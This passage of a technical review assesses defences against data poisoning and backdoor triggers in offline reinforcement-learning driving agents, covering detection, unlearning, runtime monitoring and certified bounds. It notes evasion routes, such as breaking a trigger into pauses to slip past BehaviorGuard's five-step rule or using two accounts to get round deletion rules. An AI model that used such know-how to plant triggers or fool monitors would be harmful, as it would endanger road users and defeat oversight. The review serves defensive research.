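Activation clustering looks for signs of a trigger in a network's internal activity. Gong and colleagues gave each poisoned agent a mixture of normal and triggered observations and recorded the activity in the network's second-to-last layer. They reduced each recording to three numbers and clustered the recordings into two groups. If the smaller group contained less than 35% of the observations, the method flagged that group as poisoned.

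A good detector has to find the poisoned observations without flagging too many harmless ones. Recall is the share of poisoned observations that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged observations that are poisoned. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that finds nothing. If a tenth of the observations are poisoned, a method that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. In CARLA-Lane, clustering had an average F1 of 0.42, but its results varied widely.

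| Algorithm | Return without the mark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 419 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| IQL | 420 | 89.3% | 100% | 0.94 |
| TD3+BC | 49 | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.92 |
| Behaviour cloning | 400 | 52.3% | 100% | 0.68 |
| PLAS | −34 | 7.7% | 34.0% | 0.12 |
| SAC, offline version | −16 | 8.1% | 9.4% | 0.11 |
| AWAC | 31 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BCQ | 221 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BEAR | 22 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

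Clustering found every triggered observation for the three agents that drove best, although Gong and colleagues conclude that their attack is hard to detect. Precision was lowest for behaviour cloning. At that precision, finding all 10,000 poisoned records in the CARLA-Lane log would mean flagging about 19,000 records. Most of the low detection scores belong to agents that could barely drive. Driving skill doesn't fully explain the scores, because BCQ drove moderately well but scored 0, and TD3+BC barely drove but scored 0.92.

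A developer could use these differences by training a CQL agent on a suspect log solely to find poisoned data, removing that data, and training another algorithm on the rest. Gong and colleagues did not try this. On their simulated robots, the scores for CQL were 0.21, 0 and 0.82, so it isn't a dependable detector in general. They suspect the white square is easier to find because it differs so much from the surrounding pixels. A person looking at a few flagged images would also notice it at once.

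The method needs observations that contain the trigger. A developer with the poisoned log already has them, but someone who downloads only the trained agent doesn't. The method can also raise false alarms, because it always sorts observations into two groups, even when the data is clean. In a clean driving log, one group might contain the observations from bends in the road. The published scores cover only poisoned agents, so they don't measure how often clustering would flag a clean log as poisoned.

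Spectral signatures, a related method, removes the records that produce the most unusual internal activity in the agent. The analyst must choose in advance how many to remove, and Gong and colleagues set this number to 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, which a real developer wouldn't know. Even with this help, its average F1 in CARLA-Lane was only about 0.26, judging from the combined figure of 0.34 they report for the two methods.

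Neural Cleanse doesn't need the poisoned log. It searches for a small change to the input that pushes the network towards one particular output, whatever else the input contains. In CARLA-Lane it identified one of nine poisoned agents. BAFFLE's harmful action depends on the situation (hard right in one bend, perhaps hard left in the next), so there is no single output to search for. Chen and colleagues' attack has a fixed target, a left turn, but its trigger is a manoeuvre that unfolds over time.

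Chen and colleagues decided that defences against fixed marks could not be applied directly to their attack. That is fair for Neural Cleanse, but activation clustering makes no assumption about the shape of the trigger. Testing it on a MetaDrive agent and its poisoned log would take little extra work, and the result would be informative whether or not it detected the poisoned data.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

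Gong and colleagues also tried to repair their poisoned agents by training them further on the genuine records that the attack had replaced, for a tenth of the original training time. With the trigger present, performance improved by only 1.2% in CARLA-Lane and changed by between −0.9% and +8.1% on the three robots.

The agents had little to recover in the driving test, because the white square appeared on only one step in twenty. Under that schedule, they had lost 17.2% on average, and the behaviour cloning and IQL agents had lost only 6.4% and 3.9%. A test with the 20-step mark, which did much more damage, would have measured the repair better.

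Even so, there is good reason to expect fine-tuning to fail, because the clean records never show the trigger and training on them should do little to change the network's response to it. Records that show the trigger with the correct action should work much better. The deletion attack by Wang and colleagues provides some evidence for this, since the trigger did much less damage on a hopping robot while the log still contained the harmless batch, which pairs the trigger with the original actions.

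A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build such a batch for a white square in an unknown place, but there are fewer plausible manoeuvres in traffic. A developer could collect many genuine recordings of cars passing closely, in which the ego vehicle reacts safely, and add them to the log. Neither of the two driving studies tested this, though the attackers' lookalikes show that extra recordings can stop an agent from reacting to a particular kind of traffic.

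### Making an agent forget

If a developer knows which trajectories are poisoned, retraining without them removes their influence but takes a long time. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead modifies the trained agent, which takes about 1.5% as long. It first lowers the agent's value estimates for the unwanted trajectories and raises them for the rest. It then brings the agent's estimated returns on the remaining data back towards those of the original agent.

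They tested this as a defence on three simulated robots by replacing the actions in some trajectories with 1.5 times their mean value.

| Robot | Trained on clean data | Poisoned, 1% and 5% | After forgetting, 1% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 3,357 | 2,169 and 2,059 | 3,299 and 3,421 |
| Running | 5,761 | 5,263 and 5,455 | 6,029 and 5,679 |
| Walking | 3,868 | 3,127 and 3,158 | 3,949 and 3,855 |

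The recovery is almost complete, but the method received the exact list of poisoned trajectories, and the poisoning had no trigger and lowered performance everywhere. The method's definition of forgetting also suits backdoors poorly. *TrajDeleter* counts a trajectory as forgotten when the agent performs worse in the situations it contains. If a backdoor's trigger is two cars passing at once, a developer wants the agent to drive well in that situation.

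Forgetting can even activate a backdoor. Wang and colleagues used the same method to delete their harmless batch and measured the loss caused by a ten-step trigger before and after. On the hopping robot, the loss rose from 10.8% to 25.1% with TD3+BC and from 12.8% to 33.4% with BCQ. On a walking robot trained with BCQ, the trigger did no harm before the deletion and caused a loss of 26.4% afterwards. Full retraining without the batch had a somewhat larger effect.

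Wang and colleagues note that their attack is impossible if the company allows a contributor's data to be deleted only all at once. An attacker with two accounts could probably get around that rule by uploading the harmful batch from one and the harmless batch from the other. Wang and colleagues also suggest testing the agent's response to triggers immediately before and after each deletion, but leave this to future work. The test would need to include the attacker's trigger, since ordinary driving tests could miss the change.

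### Monitoring the agent while it drives

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look at the agent's actions and don't try to find the trigger. They observe that a backdoor changes how an agent distributes probability over its actions, even slightly when the trigger is absent. Their monitor first records clean runs and calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. While the agent runs, it calculates a drift score at each step $t$ from the current probabilities $p_{t,k}$:

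$$\text{drift}_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose a driving agent's mean action probabilities in clean runs are 80% for keeping its speed, 15% for changing lane and 5% for braking, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points. If the probabilities are now 40%, 15% and 45%, the score is (16 + 0 + 64)/2 = 40. When every probability is one standard deviation from its mean, the score is 1.5.

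The monitor marks any step whose score exceeds 95% of the scores in clean runs. After five marked steps in a row, it starts to intervene. At each further step while the drift lasts, it has a 50% chance of replacing the agent's action with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on four Atari games, using attacks triggered by a small patch in the image. The table shows average scores.

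| Game | No trigger, no monitor | Trigger, no monitor | Trigger, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |

The monitor restored normal performance in all four games and didn't reduce the score when no trigger was present. It also recovered 98% of the loss when the trigger was a patch that moved around the four corners of the image over four steps, which is a little closer to a traffic manoeuvre. Two older defences, SHINE and BIRD, which try to reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tune the agent, recovered 88% and 74%. In a two-player game where the opponent's moves were the trigger, the win rate fell from 48.7% to 18.3%, and all three defences brought it back to between 43.6% and 47.8%.

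These results weaken Chen and colleagues' reason for not testing defences made for reinforcement learning. Their reason was that these defences assume the trigger is a fixed patch, but at least two of them also help against triggers made of behaviour. However, SHINE and BIRD need one to two hours of fine-tuning in the game, so using them on a driving agent would require a good simulator.

BehaviorGuard has the advantage of being fast, taking 19 minutes to calibrate and making 1,000 monitored games about 18% slower. But it would need substantial changes before it could work in a car. Its drift score compares the agent with its average behaviour and ignores the situation, so an emergency stop for a child looks the same as a backdoor that slams on the brakes. The replacement action is a worse problem. BehaviorGuard picks the most common action at the same point in clean runs, which works in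 Atari because the games repeat themselves much more closely than road journeys do. Twelve seconds into a clean run, that action might be to drive straight on, but the car might now be in a bend.

The monitor also needs clean runs for calibration. Yu and colleagues assume that the developer has only downloaded a finished agent and can't retrain it. They also assume that past driving logs or limited trials can supply the baseline. If those logs or trials come from the poisoned agent itself, the baseline already includes the slight changes that the monitor is meant to detect. A developer who has them from a clean agent that drives equally well could use that agent instead.

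An attacker who knew the five-step rule could show the trigger for four steps, pause and show it again. BAFFLE's single-step marks at regular intervals might already escape the rule. The monitor was also less stable against untargeted attacks, which include BAFFLE. Yu and colleagues have not tested attackers who try to keep the drift score low, but they name this as future work.

### Tests against attackers who know the defence

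The driving study closest to such a test, *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of poisoning. Many cars each train on their own experience and send a server changes to a shared driving model, but some of them send harmful changes. The attacker knows how the server combines the changes and can see what the honest cars send.

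Their preliminary tests show how much this knowledge can matter. In a highway simulator, the trimmed mean, a standard safeguard that discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, kept every trip free of collisions under one established attack. Under an adaptive attack, only 7% of trips were free of collisions, and the share fell to between 11% and 14% with three other ways of combining the changes. Testing the trimmed mean against only the established attack would have greatly overstated the protection it gives.

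Their own defence, SecApp, drops changes that differ from the majority, then averages only the remaining ones that are close to a central change. They tested it against thirteen attacks, including a strong adaptive one, and report that it outperformed existing defences. SecApp can't directly protect an offline log, because it compares changes from separate senders during training, and the cars in this system keep learning by driving in simulation.

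In offline reinforcement learning, attackers have already begun to adapt. *CS-GBA*, for example, describes an attack designed to get past the conservatism of algorithms such as CQL.

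## Can a limit on the damage be proved?

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a proved bound on how much a given amount of poisoning can change an agent's behaviour. It holds for every attack that uses no more than that amount, even if the attacker knows the defence. COPA, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2022, was the first method to compute such bounds for offline reinforcement learning.

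### One trajectory, one vote

COPA adapts a method for classifiers from *Deep Partition Aggregation* by Levine and Feizi (2020). The developer divides the log into, say, 50 parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action.

A hash function assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents. In a highway simulator, Wu and colleagues converted the recorded positions and speeds into whole numbers, added them up, and divided the sum by the number of parts, with the remainder determining the part. If an attacker adds a trajectory, the existing ones stay in their parts, so 49 policies train on exactly the same data as before. With a random shuffle, one extra trajectory could move many others and affect every policy. The training must also be repeatable, which in practice means fixed random seeds.

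Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to continue. Each corrupted policy can switch its vote, which narrows the gap by two, so ten switches produce a tie. If $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winning action and $n_2$ the number for its closest rival, the vote withstands

$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if a tie goes to the rival and 0 if it doesn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Braking is therefore safe against nine changes, or ten if ties favour braking. Since a replaced trajectory counts as two changes, that means four or five replacements.

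Wu and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible if nothing is known about the learning algorithm, because for some algorithms one change beyond the bound is enough to alter the action. Their example is an algorithm that finds the most similar state in its memory and copies the action with the highest reward there, so a single false record can determine what it does. Real algorithms may be harder to corrupt, but the certificate must hold without that assumption.

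### Voting over several time steps

A close vote at a single step can be easy to overturn. Suppose six policies vote on whether to brake or continue, and the car brakes on a tie. At the current step they split three to three, so the car brakes, but one corrupted policy could make it continue. Over the last seven steps, the policies cast 36 votes for braking and six for continuing, a gap of 30. If the car follows the seven-step total, each corrupted policy can switch at most seven votes, which narrows the gap by 14. Two corrupted policies can therefore narrow it by at most 28, and the car still brakes.

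Another voting rule picks the number of steps, up to a set maximum, that gives the largest average margin. In the same example, it tolerates only one corrupted policy. Two corrupted policies could make the rule switch to a one-step window, in which they would win the vote.

Old votes also delay the response to something new. Suppose the window is four steps long and all 50 policies have been voting to continue. A child then steps into the road, and all 50 vote to brake. The total at that step is still 150 to 50 for continuing. The vote is tied at the next step, and braking clearly wins only at the step after that.

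### A lower bound on the return

A driving agent can survive some wrong actions, so Wu and colleagues also calculate the lowest return that a given number of changes could cause. They first simulate the trip with no poisoning. They then raise the number of changes until another action becomes possible at some step, follow the new branch to its end, and repeat. The lowest return among all the branches is the bound.

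The search must determine which actions an attacker could bring about in each state. Suppose 20 policies cast ten votes for braking, nine for continuing and one for changing lane, and ties go against changing lane. An attacker who can switch five votes can raise the lane change to six at most. For six votes to win, braking and continuing would each have to fall to five, which would take nine switches (five from braking and four from continuing). The search can therefore leave out the branch where the car changes lane.

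The number of branches can still grow fast. If two actions are possible at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion possible trips. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the search to 400 steps in one game and 75 in another. In the highway simulator, a trip lasts only 30 steps, so they could search complete trips.

### Results in two games and a highway simulator

Wu and colleagues ran their experiments in Highway, a simulator that gives the agent the positions and speeds of all vehicles, and in two Atari games. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road on foot, and in Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle. They trained the policies with DQN, which estimates the average return of each action, and with QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the distribution of that return. None of these algorithms has the safeguards against unfamiliar actions that CQL and BCQ have.

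The table shows the results for 50 policies in Highway. Each entry gives the average return without poisoning and, in brackets, the number of changes the vote tolerated, averaged over all time steps.

| Algorithm | Current step only | Last four steps | Flexible window, up to five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 29.1 (7.16) | 13.4 (6.27) | 22.5 (6.32) |
| QR-DQN | 27.6 (6.52) | 14.1 (5.02) | 23.5 (4.61) |
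| C51 | 27.4 (7.95) | 10.6 (6.55) | 19.9 (6.69) |

Voting on the current step alone gave the best driving and the strongest certificates. A single DQN policy trained on the whole log scored 28.9, so dividing the data barely lowered the score. C51 tolerated the most changes, about eight on average, or four replaced trajectories. These averages support Wu and colleagues' claim that C51 consistently beats DQN, but not their claim that QR-DQN does. Dividing the log into more parts also helped. With 30 DQN policies, the current-step vote tolerated 4.38 changes on average.

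Voting over time did badly in Highway because good driving there requires frequent changes of action. The DQN policies changed their joint action at 56% of steps when they voted on the current step, and at 26% when they used the last four steps. In Freeway the best action is usually to keep walking, so earlier votes are a good guide to the current step, but the average number of tolerated changes rose only from 16.8 to at most 17.6. In Breakout the average was only about two under every voting rule.

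Dividing the data may do more harm with a real driving log than these results suggest, because the important manoeuvres are rare in such logs. If a log contains 20 examples of a car swerving around an obstacle, about 33 of the 50 policies will have seen none. The vote could then go against the swerve even if no data has been poisoned. Running many networks also takes longer. Fifty DQN policies with the flexible window took 79 seconds for a Freeway episode of up to 1,000 steps, compared with 2.5 seconds for one policy.

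### What the guarantees cover

The action certificate applies to any state where the votes are counted, including one that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes the same point about classifiers, for triggers that do no harm without poisoned training data. If nine added trajectories make nine policies turn left when two cars pass at once, the other 41 policies still vote as they would have without those trajectories.

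A developer can compute the certificate from the suspect log, which is usually the only one available. If the vote among policies trained on that log tolerates nine changes, and the attacker made no more than nine, the unaltered log would have given the same action. A car could count the votes as it drives and slow down when the margin is small. The certificate shows only that the poisoning didn't change the action. The action may still be unsafe, because policies trained on the unaltered log can also crash.

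The bound on return assumes a clean test environment, so it doesn't apply when an attacker performs the trigger on the road. The search also needs a fixed starting state and an environment in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Wu and colleagues suggest handling randomness by sampling the possible next states, but did not test this.

Neither certificate fits the attacks on driving agents described earlier, because COPA requires a fixed list of actions. The agents in MetaDrive output continuous values for steering and throttle, and 50 policies will almost never choose the same steering angle. A developer could divide steering into a few levels so that policies can agree. Taking the median angle would also limit an attacker's influence, but if 24 policies steer left around an obstacle, 24 steer right and two go straight, the median steers straight into the obstacle.

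### Certified and attacked amounts of poisoning

With 50 policies, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 25 changes, however large the log is. That limit is about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway log and about 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout log. Attack studies on driving agents typically poison 10% of the log.

Cutting the 1,727 hours of driving that NVIDIA advertises into 20-second recordings would give about 311,000 trajectories. An attack on 10% of them would involve about 31,000, over 1,200 times the maximum of 25 changes that the guarantee covers with 50 policies. If the same log were cut into ten-minute drives, there would be about 10,400 trajectories, and the guarantee would still cover only 25 changes, or 0.24% of the total.

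Using more policies doesn't close the gap. Tolerating added trajectories that make up 10% of a log requires at least one policy for every five trajectories, even if every vote is unanimous. Each policy would then learn from at most five trajectories on average, or 100 seconds of driving in the NVIDIA example.

Some limit of this kind may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate poisoning only in proportion to $N/n$. If that is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The conjecture concerns classifiers, and for them too the amount of poisoning that can be certified against falls sharply on harder tasks. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 images added to the training set for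 handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs.

BAFFLE is an even worse match for COPA because it alters 10% of the steps at random. A 200-step trip would contain about 20 altered steps, so practically every trajectory counts as poisoned. Software that miscalculates rewards throughout a log would also alter every trajectory.

The certificate is more useful against an outsider who can supply only a few recordings. A developer could strengthen it by splitting the data by who supplied it. If each of the 60 driving-school cars that recorded L2D had its own policy, a dishonest driver who always used the same car could corrupt only one vote, however many trips that driver recorded. The same proof would apply, as long as nobody could record under another car's identity. The drawback is that each policy would learn from only one car's trips. Wu and colleagues did not test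 this approach.

### Adding noise to the training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtain their guarantees from differential privacy. This is a way of training with added noise so that a few changed records have only a limited effect on the probability of any result. It also limits the effect on the average return. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, and an agent trained this way on clean data has an average return of $J$, then a poisoned agent's average return is at least

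$$e^{-\epsilon}\,(J-b\,\delta)$$

The numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ describe how much the changed records can affect the result. They grow as the attacker changes more records and shrink as the noise increases. If $J$ is 90, $b$ is 100, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the poisoned agent still averages at least 54.

This bound allows for continuous actions and random events in the environment. The proof would also work for a test environment that includes a particular manoeuvre, such as two cars passing at once, though Liu and colleagues did not try this. They give one version for altered trajectories and another for altered single steps, which suits attacks like BAFFLE better.

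They also certify individual actions, but only when the policy chooses from a fixed list. They train 50 policies with different random noise and compare the share of policies that choose each action. If 90% choose braking and 10% choose continuing, the poisoning can at worst reduce the first share to $0.9e^{-\epsilon}$ and raise the second to $0.1e^{\epsilon}$, ignoring $\delta$ and sampling error. Braking remains the more common choice as long as $\epsilon$ is below 1.1.

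The test for continuous actions used a simulated running robot trained with IQL on 2,000 trajectories. It scored 96.5 without noise or poisoning, and 87.0 with a medium amount of noise. The table shows the noisy version's scores under two simple attacks that changed the rewards, and the guaranteed minimum score under any attack on the same share of trajectories.

| Trajectories altered | Random rewards | Reversed rewards | Guaranteed minimum |
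|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

If these guarantees are right, they cover the amounts of poisoning used in attacks on driving agents, but there are two reasons to doubt them. First, the privacy loss adds up over every training update. The stated batch size of 32 suggests that each update uses 32 trajectories, about three of which would be poisoned at a 10% rate. Their combined effect could exceed the noise in a single update, and it would then be hard to guarantee more than half the return after even a few updates. Second, Chen and colleagues tried DP-SGD, a related method, with much less noise, and it did not stop their attack at a 10% poisoning rate.

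The other problem is that the estimate of $J$ treats results as independent when they may not be. Liu and colleagues measure $J$ in 500 episodes and lower the estimate by 8.7% of the range of possible returns to allow for sampling error at 99.9% confidence. But the episodes come from only 50 policies, ten from each, and for 50 independent results the same formula gives 28%. The actual error may be much smaller if the policies perform alike, but one can't assume that in a proof. Someone should recalculate both steps before a developer relies on the 10% figure.

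The reported percentages also appear to overstate the improvement over COPA. Liu and colleagues report that performance in Freeway falls by at most half with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA, which suggests a 900-fold improvement. But their log has only 976 trajectories, and COPA's percentage apparently refers to the log of 121,892. The improvement is therefore about 7-fold, from ten trajectories to about 70, or about 14-fold if the attacker replaces trajectories, since COPA counts a replacement twice and so tolerates only five.

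For individual actions, the advantage over COPA depends on the game. In Freeway, DQN policies trained with the most noise tolerated an average of 102 altered trajectories, compared with 10 for COPA, at nearly the same return. In Breakout, DQN policies trained with a medium amount of noise scored about as well as COPA's and tolerated an average of 7.6 altered trajectories, compared with 6.6 for COPA. With the most noise, the average rose to 16.9, but the return fell from 321 to 268. Liu and colleagues did not test their method on driving, so Highway remains the only driving environment in which either method has produced a certificate.

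### Newer certificates for supervised learning

No newer certificate for offline reinforcement learning appears to have been published by late 2026. Recent work on supervised learning instead calculates which network weights an attacker could produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range for every weight during training. If each update averages 100 records with a learning rate of 0.1, and one poisoned record can contribute any gradient between −1 and 1, that record adds an uncertainty of 0.001 in either direction to the weight. After 1,000 such updates the uncertainty is at least 1, and in practice it grows faster because later gradients depend on weights that are already uncertain.

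One of their tests uses a network that predicts steering angles from recorded video, and bounds its output when an attacker has altered some of the labels. This shows that a certificate can handle continuous steering, but the network only learns to reproduce recorded angles. The bound does not cover where a car would end up after a series of slightly wrong angles.

These ranges can be much wider than what an attacker could achieve. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by writing the attack, every training update and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its solution is the worst possible attack, so the bound is exact for a given random seed and order of the data. Solving the problem takes so much computation that they demonstrate the method only on small linear models. Applying it to offline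 reinforcement learning would be harder still, because methods such as CQL compute their training targets from the network's own earlier estimates, which the poisoning can also change.
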